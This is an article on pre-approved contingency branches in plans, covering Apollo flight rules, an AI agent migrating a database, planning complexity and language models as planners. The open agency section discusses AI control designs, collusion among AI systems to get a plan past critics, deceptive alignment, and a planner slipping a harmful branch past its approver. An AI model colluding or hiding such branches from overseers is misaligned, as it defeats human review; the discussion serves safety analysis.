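# Contingency branches approved in advance: theory, record and limits

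## Approving a plan together with its branches

A contingency branch is part of a plan that applies only if a stated condition holds. Organisations often approve such branches along with the plan itself, so that the people or machines doing the work can respond when the condition arises without asking for approval again. Spaceflight controllers, airline pilots, armies and emergency services all work this way to some degree, as do some AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The practice remains difficult because branches multiply as a plan gets longer, and because sooner or later something happens that no branch covers.

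### Terms and a working example

A *plan* here means a written description of the actions that should lead to a goal. The *approver* is the person or body that reviews and authorises the plan before work starts, and the *executor* is the person, crew, program or AI agent that carries it out. Each *branch* has a *trigger*, the observable condition that selects it. The condition must be observable because the executor can act only on what it can detect, such as a low pressure reading, and not on a hidden leak.

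Suppose a company wants an AI agent to move its customer database to a new server. The job takes ten steps, and engineers who know the system can foresee two possible surprises at each step.

| Step | First surprise | Second surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | The disk fills up | The backup file is damaged |
| 2. Restore the backup on a test machine | The restore fails | The restore takes too long |
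| 3. Set up the new server | It has too little storage | It runs the wrong software version |
| 4. Copy the table definitions | The new server rejects a data type | Two tables have the same name |
| 5. Copy the records | The connection drops | The copying slows the old server for customers |
| 6. Send across new changes as customers make them | The new server falls behind | The new server rejects a change |
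| 7. Compare the two copies | Row counts differ | The comparison overruns its time limit |
| 8. Close the old database to new entries | A forgotten program keeps writing | A long transaction blocks the closure |
| 9. Point the company's programs to the new server | One program cannot connect | Many requests fail |
| 10. Watch for a day, then archive the old database | The new server is slow | A customer reports a missing record |

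Three of the twenty branches might read as follows.

- Step 5, dropped connection. Trigger: no data has arrived for 60 seconds. Action: resume from the last complete table, at most three times. Stopping point: go on to step 6 when the copy is complete; after a third failure, delete the partial copy, leave the old server running and report.
- Step 7, differing row counts. Trigger: a table has different row counts on the two servers in two comparisons five minutes apart. Action: copy that table again, once, and repeat the comparison. Stopping point: go on to step 8 if the counts match; otherwise halt and send the approver the name of the table.
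- Step 9, failing requests. Trigger: more than 2 per cent of requests fail over five minutes. Action: point the programs back to the old server, reopen it for writing, and save to a file whatever customers entered on the new server in the meantime. Stopping point: halt there, because the approver decides what happens to the saved entries.

Without the branches, the ten steps are a fixed sequence, and an agent that loses its connection at step 5 has no instructions. At the other extreme, the company could tell the agent to move the database by Monday and use its judgement. This would give the agent permission to improvise, since the approver would have authorised a goal without knowing which actions would follow. With a branching plan, the agent judges which situation it is in and carries out the response the approver has already chosen for that situation.

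A *policy* gives an action for every state the executor can be in, which makes it a function from states to actions. A branching plan is only a partial function, with gaps where neither the main line nor any trigger applies. An *uncovered event* either falls into such a gap or triggers a branch that is wrong for it. If the agent finds medical records at step 5 that the law forbids it to move abroad, no trigger applies. If requests fail at step 9 because the company's payment provider is down, a trigger does apply, but going back to the old server interrupts customers a second time without fixing the failure.

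The *default action* is what the executor must do when it recognises an uncovered event, for example stop, leave the old server running and ask. Adding a default turns the branching plan into a policy, though a crude one, because every unforeseen event gets the same response. Stopping can also do harm. At step 3 it only delays the work by an afternoon, but just after step 8 it leaves customers unable to place orders.

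### The forms that branches take

A mission rule, or flight rule, is a written agreement, made before a spaceflight, on what to do if a given failure occurs. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, described the Apollo rules as agreements among NASA management, flight crews, flight controllers, programme offices and contractors. One Apollo 11 rule covered the loss of all telemetry from the lunar lander during its powered descent. The crew was to abort if the loss came before "low gate", a point late in the approach, and to land if it came after.

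A non-normal checklist, found in the quick reference handbook, gives pilots the steps for one aircraft fault or emergency. In military planning, a branch is an alternative course within an operation, and a sequel is the next operation, which depends on how the first one ended. An emergency playbook assigns tasks to people for an event such as a flood or a cyberattack. A decision tree is a diagram with a question at each fork and an action at the end of each path. In a plan written as code, the triggers are if-statements that a computer can run.

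### Why people approve branches early

The most obvious reason to approve branches along with the plan is that there may be no time to approve them later. Keyser wrote that Apollo flight controllers sometimes had no time to review possible actions, "only time to respond". The people carrying out a plan may also be out of contact, like a submarine crew under water or a spacecraft crew behind the Moon, and then they can't ask for approval even if there is time.

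Another reason to approve the branches with the plan is to settle who has the authority to act. Keyser held that failing to act because nobody had settled who was responsible could be as disastrous as taking the wrong action. Settling authority also means controlling late changes. After NASA completed the first of two late prelaunch tests for Apollo 8, the mission director had to approve any rule change that affected safety, though he could do so orally if time was short.

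Early review is also calmer, and it leaves time for disagreements that could not be argued out during the operation itself. While preparing the first lunar landing, planners found that for some landing sites the ground would lose telemetry and tracking of the lander between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The contractors proposed changes to hardware, software and procedures, but the programme office refused to alter the spacecraft because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts thought voice contact was enough there, while the flight controllers considered all communications mandatory and wanted the lander to turn to point its antenna better. The crew eventually agreed to make the turn if necessary. After simulations, everyone accepted that constant telemetry was not absolutely required, provided the ground had adequate data for each decision to continue the descent.

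### What it costs

Reviewing the branches takes a lot of work. Apollo's mission development phase began about two years before the first launch of a new flight programme. Drafting specific rules began about six months before a given flight, and testing them in simulation began about 90 days before lift-off. According to Keyser, the cycle of simulating, reviewing and rewriting continued until launch. NASA's flight control organisation spent most of its time and resources on planning and training before missions, and Tindall called the planning "truly an immense task" in *Techniques of Controlling the Trajectory*. A company moving a database will not spend two years on the plan, but somebody who understands each step still has to read twenty triggers, twenty actions and twenty stopping points.

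False confidence is harder to measure. A list of twenty signed branches looks equally thorough whether it covers nearly everything that could go wrong or only a small part of it. The approver may then give the executor more freedom, or watch it less closely, than the list justifies.

Triggers can also fail. Row counts can differ at step 7 because customers are placing orders during the comparison, in which case the agent recopies a healthy table. They can also match while the contents of the rows are wrong, and then the agent goes on to step 8 with a damaged copy. Sometimes the executor can't evaluate the trigger at all. Apollo simulations frequently turned up rules that controllers lacked the time or data to apply. NASA rewrote those rules, but the simulations may not have caught them all.

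### The open agency model

In the database example, one AI agent might both write the plan and carry it out. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued for separating the two. *The Open Agency Model*, from early 2023, describes an "open agency" in which several generative models propose plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule. Further systems monitor the results so that the plan can change in response. Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent whose goals and plans are internal to it and perhaps unreadable. In his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, humans choose among the plans, with AI systems as advisers.

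The arrangement divides the work by role. Drexler allows that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles, so its safety does not come from using weak models. For the database move, one model would draft the ten steps and twenty branches, and a second would look for any branch that could lose data. The company's chief engineer would amend and sign the plan. An agent with access to the two servers would then move the database, and a monitor would compare the agent's log with the signed plan.

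The plan must be readable before execution so that the human can choose between options and the monitor can compare the actions with the plan. When one system writes the plan and another carries it out, part of this readability comes automatically, because the plan has to leave the first system in a form the second can use. Drexler notes that plans are not Transformer activations (the internal numbers of a language model), and he suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. But a person may still not understand a plan that a machine can follow. In a comment now in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agreed that putting messages into human language does not guarantee that humans can interpret them.

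Branches fit the model well. Drexler holds that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, and he concludes that corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction, is built in. The branch "Halt and send the approver the name of the table" is a small example of a plan for revision. Branches that let the agent continue shift some of the revision to before the run starts, which saves time but removes a human decision from the run.

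A reader who commented under Drexler's post calculated that picking one proposal out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. A choice among four billion proposals therefore conveys about 32 bits, while a proposal for an advanced task runs to thousands of bytes. The reader recommended repeated feedback instead of a single selection. By the same arithmetic, an approver who accepts or rejects the database plan as a whole contributes one bit. Separate verdicts on its twenty branches contribute up to twenty bits, and rewriting a trigger can contribute more than that. This seems a good reason to let approvers edit branches rather than only sign them.

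### Does the planner contain the whole problem?

The best-known objection is older than the open agency post. In July 2022, Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* criticised Drexler's earlier proposal to divide advanced AI into many specialised services. Soares wrote both sides of a dialogue with an "Imaginary Eric", and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. He argued that either the separate services lack what is central to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem of making a capable system pursue the aims its makers intend. In an open agency, the planner is the part most likely to have that much general intelligence, because it has to understand the world well enough to find plans that people could not.

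The reply came in a discussion of a related design, which davidad presented in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. (Davidad is the pen name of David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He has since replaced that draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI, which he still counts as an open agency architecture.) When a reader put Soares's passage to him, davidad accepted that the component that does the engineering would have "enough AGI". He proposed to direct it with formal specifications, which define mathematically what a solution must satisfy, and to have software check its solutions against them. He also conceded that the design bypasses the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever.

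Drexler answered too, apparently taking the quotation for a language model's imitation of Soares. He said he had never assumed limited intelligence. He claimed that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions designers can easily create: many different systems, adversarial roles, restricted communication and one-off decisions. A planner that wants to get something past its critics would need all of them to cooperate, or at least stay silent. Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, lists deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its makers' aims, among the real remaining risks and treats it as a problem of engineering and governance.

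Soares also objected that undivided systems would become dangerously powerful before humans with divided ones could do anything about it. Reviewing plans more carefully does not address this objection. The replies do make progress on his first objection, because they replace the question of whether we can trust the planner with whether we can check the plan, and a plan can be easier to check than a mind. But checking a plan is not easy either, and neither side had experimental evidence. Another commenter under Drexler's post argued that a written plan is insufficient evidence, and that someone should also examine the planner's internal activity for signs of deception while it writes.

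Branches make the check harder, because a planner that knows the system better than its approver also knows better which triggers will fire. Suppose the branch for the second surprise at step 7 is to skip the comparison and go on if it has not finished within an hour. If the database is so large that the comparison never finishes in that time, the approver has authorised a move with no comparison at all. The approver could read every word of the plan and still mistake the branch for a minor convenience in a rare case, and the planner need not have intended any harm.

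## Finding plans that cover every foreseen outcome, and how hard it is

An engineer can write the twenty branches of the database plan from experience. A program called a planner can also derive branches from a formal description of the system. If the description is right, the resulting plan is guaranteed to reach the goal under every outcome the description allows, a guarantee that experience can't provide. Finding such a plan takes computing time and memory, in the worst case an enormous amount.

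### A planning problem in five parts

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, defines a planning problem by five things:

- *A*, the state variables. Each is a fact that is either true or false, and a state gives a value to every one of them.
- *I*, a formula that describes the initial states. The executor may start in any state that fits it.
- *O*, the operators, or possible actions. Each has a precondition, which must hold before the action, and an effect. A nondeterministic effect has several possible outcomes, and nobody can tell beforehand which will occur.
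- *G*, a formula that describes the goal states.
- *V*, the observable variables. Triggers may mention only these.

The problem is fully observable if *V* contains every variable, and the executor can observe nothing if *V* is empty. Most real problems lie between these two cases, and planning researchers call them partially observable.

Suppose the connection drops during step 5 of the database move, and the agent doesn't know whether the failed attempt left a partial table on the new server. Two variables are enough to describe this situation.

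| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| *A* | *p*: a partial table is on the new server; *d*: the complete table is there |
| *I* | *d* is false; *p* may be true or false |
| *O* | *delete*: no precondition, makes *p* false; *copy*: requires *p* to be false, makes *d* true |
| *G* | *d* is true |
| *V* | *p* |

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever the unknown facts are. Here it is *delete*, then *copy*. Deleting first ensures that there is no partial table, so the agent can copy without checking whether there was one. In a contingent plan, the agent checks whether *p* is true. If it is, the agent performs *delete* and then *copy*; otherwise, it performs only *copy*. This plan has one branch and avoids an unnecessary deletion.

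Now suppose the server returns an error when the agent tries to delete a table that isn't there, so *delete* requires *p* to be true. The contingent plan still works, but there is no longer a conformant plan. A fixed sequence may use an operator only if its precondition holds in every state the executor could be in, and at the start neither operator's precondition does.

An approver has good reason to like a conformant plan where one exists, because it has no triggers that could misfire. Such plans can exist even where one wouldn't expect them, as Bonet (2006) shows with the game of Mastermind in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*. In Mastermind, a player guesses a secret colour code and learns after each guess how many colours are right and how many of those are in the right place. People normally use the earlier answers to choose each guess, but for a version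 with three positions and three colours, Bonet gives three guesses, fixed in advance, whose answers always determine the code.

### Belief states

If the executor might not be able to observe everything, the planner has to track a belief state, the set of states the executor might be in. In the example, the initial belief state contains two states, one with a partial table and one without. After *delete*, it contains one.

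In general, the planner applies an operator *o* to each state in the belief state *b* and collects all the states that could result. Then, for each observation the executor might make, the planner keeps only the resulting states that agree with it. Each observation therefore gives its own belief state, and a contingent plan needs a continuation for each of them. A conformant plan ignores observations, so applying *o* to *b* gives only one belief state.

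With *n* binary variables there are 2ⁿ states, and since a belief state can include or exclude each one, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. Three variables give 8 states and 256 sets, or 255 without the empty set, which would mean that no situation is possible. Ten variables give 1,024 states and 2^1024 sets, about 1.8 × 10^308, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The database plan needs more than ten variables, because it has twenty foreseeable surprises and each needs at least one.

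Plans can be correspondingly long. Haslum and Jonsson proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that if a conformant plan exists, one exists with at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps, because any steps that lead back to an earlier belief state can be cut. Most useful plans are far shorter than this limit.

### How planners search

The basic method for finding contingent plans is AND-OR search. At each point the plan needs only one operator that works (OR), and then a continuation for every possible observation (AND). The procedure starts from a belief state *b* and runs as follows.

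1. If every state in *b* is a goal state, return an empty plan.
2. If *b* has already occurred on this path, give the path up, because the plan is going round in a circle.
3. Otherwise pick an operator whose precondition holds in every state of *b*, and compute the states it could lead to.
4. Split these states by what the executor would observe, and run the whole procedure on each part.
5. If every part yields a plan, return the operator followed by one branch per observation. If any part fails, go back to 3 and try another operator. When no operator is left, report failure.

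In the version of the example where *delete* can cause an error, the agent sees *p* before it acts, so the search starts from two belief states, each containing one state. If a partial table is present, the only possible first action is *delete*, followed by *copy*. If there is no partial table, *copy* alone reaches the goal.

Trying operators in arbitrary order soon takes too long on larger problems, so practical planners estimate how far each belief state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. A well-known example is Contingent-FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman presented in 2005. It stores each belief state as the formula for the initial states together with the actions and observations since then, rather than listing every possible state, and uses a logic solver to check whether a fact holds in all of them. It estimates the distance to the goal by solving an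 easier problem in which actions never undo anything and counting the steps in that solution. The estimate will be too low where actions interfere with each other, which can slow the search but can't make the finished plan wrong.

### Retrying until it works

Step 2 of the search forbids loops, and some problems have no solution without them. Rintanen's example is throwing a die until it shows a six. No number of throws guarantees a six. The chance of not having thrown one is about 16 per cent after ten throws and about 0.01 per cent after fifty. Planning researchers therefore distinguish two guarantees. A strong plan reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps, whatever happens. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but every state it can lead to still has a route to the goal.

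The weaker guarantee depends on an assumption called fairness. As defined in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026), fairness means that if the executor applies an action infinitely often in the same state, each of the action's possible outcomes occurs infinitely often. Dice satisfy this assumption, but a network connection may not. If the connection dropped because somebody cut the cable, an agent with the branch "resume until the copy is complete" will keep trying to resume forever.

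The branch in the database plan instead stops cleanly after a third failure. That makes it a strong plan only if the approver accepts the clean stop as a goal state alongside the finished copy. I think the main practical lesson of the distinction is that many real tasks have a strong plan only once the approver has said which ways of stopping are acceptable.

*Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012) introduced PRP, a planner that builds strong cyclic plans for fully observable problems. PRP first finds a plan as if it could choose the outcome of every action. It then simulates the other outcomes. Whenever one of them leads to a state for which it has no action yet, it plans from that state and adds the result to its policy. It records only the facts about a state that matter for the choice of action. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023) reported in *PRP Rebooted*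 that its successor, PR2, set a new state of the art.

Sometimes neither kind of plan exists. *FONDANT* (2026) describes a planner that can then look for a best-effort plan. Such a plan may fail, but no other plan succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more.

### The worst case

The time or memory a computer might need just to decide whether a plan exists depends on what the executor can see and on whether actions have predictable results. In the table, "grows" means grows with the length of the problem's description.

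| Kind of planning | Complexity class | Worst-case requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: one known initial state, predictable actions, a fixed sequence | PSPACE | Memory that grows polynomially |
| Contingent, with full observability | EXP | Time that grows exponentially |
| Conformant, with no observations | EXPSPACE | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Contingent, with partial observability | 2-EXP | Time that grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2ⁿ) |

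Each problem is *complete* for its class, meaning that some algorithm solves it within the stated limit and that any other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, so it is as hard as anything in the class. Tom Bylander proved the result for classical planning in 1994, and Michael Littman proved the one for full observability in 1997. Haslum and Jonsson proved the result for conformant planning, and Rintanen proved the remaining one in 2004. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, a 2016 tutorial by Rintanen, describes PSPACE-complete problems as presumably intractable and problems complete for EXP or any higher class as provably intractable.

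The proof also shows where the difficulty comes from. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Classical planning can imitate such a machine if the tape is fairly short. Some variables record the symbol in each cell, others record the machine's position and internal state, and each operator makes one move. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

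Branching adds *alternation*. In an alternating machine, some configurations accept if at least one possible next move leads to acceptance, and others accept only if all of them do. The planner imitates the first kind by choosing an operator, and the second with a nondeterministic operator and a branch for every outcome. Alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in exponential time, so the complexity here is EXP.

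Hidden facts add an exponential amount of memory. The problem can't have a variable for every cell of an exponentially long tape, so Rintanen gives it variables for the contents of just one "watched" cell, and the initial state leaves open which cell that is. For a tape of 1,024 cells, ten variables are enough to hold the watched cell's number. The plan must succeed whichever cell is watched, so it has to represent every cell correctly. Combining the long tape with alternation gives 2-EXP.

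These results assume nondeterministic actions. If only the initial state is uncertain, the complexity of planning drops from 2-EXP to EXPSPACE under partial observability and from EXP to PSPACE under full observability. A predictable action turns each possible state into exactly one state, so the number of possibilities never grows, and observations can only divide them into smaller sets. Haslum and Jonsson found that conformant planning also drops to PSPACE if, in addition, the effects of an action don't depend on the state. The difficulty of planning therefore depends a good deal on whether surprises are discoverable facts that already hold or events that happen during the run.

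Finding a plan that works with a probability of, say, 95 per cent is harder than finding one that is certain to work. Rintanen reports that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that, without observations, the question of whether such a plan exists is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Longer plans may keep raising the probability of success, so there is no length at which a planner can safely stop looking. Limiting the length of the plan makes the question decidable again.

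### Does a limit on branch points help?

An approver with little time might ask for a plan with at most three branch points. Such a limit makes the planner's job harder, even though it rules out most plans. Bonet proved that under full observability the problem is EXP-complete without a limit and EXPSPACE-complete with at most *k* branch points on any path. EXPSPACE contains EXP, and most theorists expect it to be larger.

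A planner with unlimited branches can have the executor check the state after every action, so it can deal with each state separately. When branches are limited, the executor cannot check the state between branch points, so the planner must find a sequence of actions that works for a whole set of states at once, which is conformant planning. If no branches are allowed (*k* = 0), the two problems are identical.

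Bonet's hardness proof assumes that branching is an explicit operator with its own preconditions, and he left open whether the result holds without that assumption. Each of his branch points also has a separate continuation for every state that might occur, so even a plan with only one branch point could be long.

More importantly, the result covers plans of any length, including exponentially long ones that nobody could read. If the plan may have only polynomially many steps, contingent planning is PSPACE-complete, and Bonet showed that limiting it to *k* branch points puts it at level 2*k* + 4 or below of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, in which each level allows one more switch between "there is a choice" and "for every outcome". So for plans short enough to approve, limiting the branch points probably makes the search easier. But the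 limit may also rule out every plan that works, as the *delete* example showed for a limit of zero.

### What the worst case means for ordinary plans

The complexity results rule out a planner that is fast on every problem, but they don't show that any particular problem is hard. The database move, for example, has a ten-step plan, and an engineer can think of a response to each surprise in a minute or two. Rintanen's tutorial points out that sequential plans for real tasks often have polynomial length, which brings the problem down to NP, and that good heuristics exist. In many applications, finding a plan is trivial and the effort goes into finding a good one.

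According to Rintanen, the executor cannot avoid the difficulty by planning only the next action and replanning after each observation if it is to keep the same guarantee. To know that an action is a safe first step towards a goal, one must know that a complete plan starting with that action exists. People who replan as they go save effort by giving up the guarantee.

The results also don't show whether the description is right. A planner can prove that its plan covers every outcome of every operator in *O*, but the proof doesn't cover the payment provider going down during step 9 if nobody wrote that possibility down. For a task like the database move, I expect most of the difficulty to be in getting the operators right and very little in the search.

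### Language models as planners

Until recently it was reasonable to doubt that language models could plan at all. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports a test on 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition, with every plan checked by a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, solved 234 with half an hour per task.

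The results varied widely by domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but in another it solved 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, so familiar words explain little of its score. The models used far more computing power than the planners, which often need only seconds on a single processor core. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are probably a lower bound on what the best ones can do now.

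But all these tasks had a known initial state and predictable actions, so none needed a branch. The results therefore concern the easiest kind of planning problem in the complexity table.

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tasks with hidden facts. In one set of 100 problems, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. "Conservative" methods planned only as far as the observed facts allowed, then looked again. "Aggressive" methods filled in the missing facts with assumptions, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when an action failed. Both solved a similar share of the problems. The aggressive methods generally had more failed actions, but they needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model when they had good statistics about the building.

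Neither method is contingent planning, which would specify in advance what to do if the door is there and what to do if it isn't. One finding suggests that models may not tend to write such branches unprompted. When models translated the problem into a formal description, they treated the statistics almost as facts. If a room lies to the east 86 per cent of the time and the model writes only that it lies to the east, the plan has no branch for the other 14 per cent of cases. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that such omissions are to be expected, because an agent that reasons over a growing text log has no proper belief state, and that more reasoning over the log won't supply one.

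A contingent planner must also recognise dead ends, as in step 5 of the AND-OR search. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its fifty. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it had to give the whole plan in advance, but the systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of episodes. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and old by then, so the best current models may not do as badly. A model with this weakness would produce a plausible branch for a situation with no way out, and an approver would have trouble telling it from a good one.

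One way round the problem is to have the model write software that does the planning. Katz, Kokel and colleagues favour this in *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026) because a plan a model produces in one go isn't guaranteed to be valid, and a failure to find a plan doesn't mean that none exists. In *LeanPlan* (2026), AI coding agents wrote heuristics for thirteen domains, with machine-checked proofs that the heuristics never overestimate the distance to the goal. A planner using these heuristics solved more tasks than Scorpion, a leading planner for finding the shortest plans. LeanPlan so far handles only actions with predictable outcomes. The same approach looks attractive for contingent plans, since a conventional planner could compute the branches and the approver could concentrate on whether the operators describe the system accurately.

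Planners that learn their description of the world from data can also use branches. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) adds a single branch point to plans made with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. The method samples many possible futures and searches for two plans that start the same way. After the first or second stretch of actions, it sorts the futures into two groups by what the agent would observe, then assigns each group the original plan or the alternative, whichever should reach the goal sooner. In one example, a good plan is to check a switch and then walk to whichever door is open, which no fixed sequence of actions can express.

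## How fast branches multiply, and how rules reduce their number

The database plan has ten steps and twenty branches. At each step the agent meets the first surprise, the second surprise or neither, so if it always carries on to the next step, the run can take 3^10 = 59,049 different paths. An approver who spent five minutes on each path would need about 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

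### Counting the paths

Most of those paths contain several surprises, so limiting the number of surprises removes nearly all the paths. One path has no surprises and 20 have exactly one. Another 180 have exactly two, because there are 45 ways to choose two steps out of ten and four combinations of surprises for each pair.

| Limit on surprises | Paths | Review time | Chance that the run stays within the limit |
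|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | 1 | 5 minutes | 35% |
| At most one | 21 | 1.75 hours | 74% |
| At most two | 201 | 17 hours | 93% |
| At most three | 1,161 | 97 hours | 99% |
| No limit | 59,049 | 4,900 hours | 100% |

The figures in the last column are based on a 10 per cent chance of a surprise at each step, whatever happened before. Real surprises tend to cluster. A bad network can drop the connection at step 5, make the new server fall behind at step 6 and slow the comparison at step 7. Runs with three or more surprises are therefore probably more common than the table shows.

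Stopping at surprises also reduces the number of paths. If the agent halted at every surprise, there would be only 21 paths, because no run could contain a second surprise. If one of the two possible surprises at each step ended the run and the other let it continue, there would be 2,047. Stopping does mean that the agent returns to the approver more often.

### Twenty rules instead of 59,049 paths

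The approver can review rules instead of paths if the right response to a surprise never depends on earlier surprises. Twenty rules, one per surprise, then cover all 59,049 paths, and reviewing the rules takes 100 minutes.

This requires the strong assumption that, once a branch ends and the agent returns to the main line, everything that later steps, triggers and actions rely on is as if the surprise had never happened. Resuming a dropped connection meets this condition because the result is the same complete copy.

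Other responses affect later steps. Suppose the new server has too little storage at step 3, and the approved response is to leave out the archive of old orders and copy it after the move. At step 7, the archive has 40 million rows on the old server and none on the new one. The agent therefore follows the rule for differing row counts and copies the archive onto a server that has no room for it. The disk fills up, and the new server stops accepting customers' changes. Both rules are sensible, and an approver who read them separately would sign both.

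Adding an exception to the step 7 rule ("ignore tables that step 3 left out") fixes this, provided the agent remembers which tables those were. Finding such interactions is harder than fixing them. Checking all 180 pairs of surprises at five minutes each takes 15 hours, which is most of the 17 hours that the rules were supposed to save. A faster method is to list what each branch changes and relies on, and examine only the pairs where an earlier branch changes something that a later one needs. This method can still miss an interaction that appears only after three surprises.

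### Can a table cover every situation?

In 1989 AI researchers argued over a more ambitious idea, Marcel Schoppers's proposal for "universal plans", in which a designer works out in advance what a robot should do in every situation it could meet. The robot would read its sensors, look up the situation and act. Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* called this "an (almost) universally bad idea" and gave a counting argument against it.

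A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2^n situations. If it can perform any combination of *a* actions at once, it has 2^a possible responses to each situation. A table that assigns one response to every situation can therefore be filled in (2^a)^(2^n) ways.

Ginsberg considered storing the robot's table in an electronic circuit made of *g* gates. Each gate has two inputs and one output, which allows 16 types of gate. The gates and actions together have 2*g* + *a* inputs, and each input comes from one of *g* + *n* sources. So there are at most 16^g × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits of that size.

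For every table to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as tables. With one action and 20 sensors, one for each surprise in the database plan, this requires about 31,000 gates. With 30 sensors it requires about 20 million. Slightly smaller circuits are of little use, since circuits of 30,000 gates can represent at most one in 2^36,000 of the tables for 20 sensors. Accepting tables that are only approximately right doesn't avoid the problem, because Ginsberg's count with a single action already covers the decision whether to act.

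The argument is correct, but it concerns arbitrary tables, most of which are random noise. David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an astronomically large circuit. Useful functions have structure, in that many combinations of inputs never occur and many others need the same response.

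Chapman's second reply was that a program with a little memory can work with far fewer rules than Ginsberg's table, which depends only on what the sensors show at that moment. To demonstrate this, Chapman took up Ginsberg's challenge of stacking blocks to spell "fruitcake" and wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. Blockhead keeps a handful of markers, such as one on the block it is copying and one on the top of the new stack. To free a block, it moves whatever lies on top to the table without identifying it. With a central circuit of 152 gates, Blockhead acts correctly in all of the roughly 10^56 arrangements of 45 blocks.

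The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which read the positions of the simulated blocks directly instead of working them out from an image. Copying a stack is also a very regular task. Chapman conceded that Pengi, a more serious program he had built with Philip Agre on the same principles, could not recognize some kinds of novel situation.

Schoppers disputed Ginsberg's assumption that the sensors are independent. In the database plan, 20 independent sensors would allow 1,048,576 situations, but with at most one surprise per step only 59,049 can arise. Variables reduce the size of a plan even more. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, calculated that a plan for *N* blocks has to deal with about *N*^*N* situations, while actual universal plans grow only as *N*^3. For ten blocks, that means ten billion situations but a plan whose size is proportional to a thousand.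 The rule at step 7 of the database plan, "copy that table again", also uses a variable. It covers any table, so a database with 500 tables needs one rule instead of 500.

The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored reactions that use space to save time, and disliked both extremes. Ginsberg objected to the claim to cover everything, but wrote that he would not argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or "even for all the vaguely likely ones". He also accepted Nils Nilsson's suggestion that one entry in a universal plan's table could be "plan", which sends the robot off to think, though he held that this reduces the table to a store of ready-made plans. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* separated plans that specify an action for every situation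 from those that cover only some. A contingency plan that an approver can read is nearly always of the second kind, and its default action serves the same purpose as Nilsson's entry.

### Small, fast and complete

Chapman and Schoppers had shown that some useful policies are tiny. This left open whether enough ingenuity could always find a compact one. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved that it almost certainly can't. They considered policies with three properties:

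- *small*: the policy's size grows only polynomially with the description of the problem
- *fast*: choosing the next action takes only polynomial time
- *complete*: the policy reaches the goal from every state from which anyone could reach it

If policies with all three properties existed for every planning problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

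The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. In 3SAT, the puzzle is to choose true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations. There are at most 8*n*^3 different clauses, so Jonsson and Bäckström could build a single planning problem for each *n*, with actions that set variables and tick off satisfied clauses. The initial state determines the puzzle, because every clause not in it starts out ticked. The executor can reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and never needs more than 8*n*^3 + 2*n* steps. A small, fast and complete policy would therefore solve every puzzle of that size quickly, and by a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, the hierarchy would collapse.

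The difficulty arises even though the plans in this proof are short and no action undoes anything. The theorem also holds however long the designers work on the policy beforehand and whatever method they use to compress it, including variables like Schoppers's.

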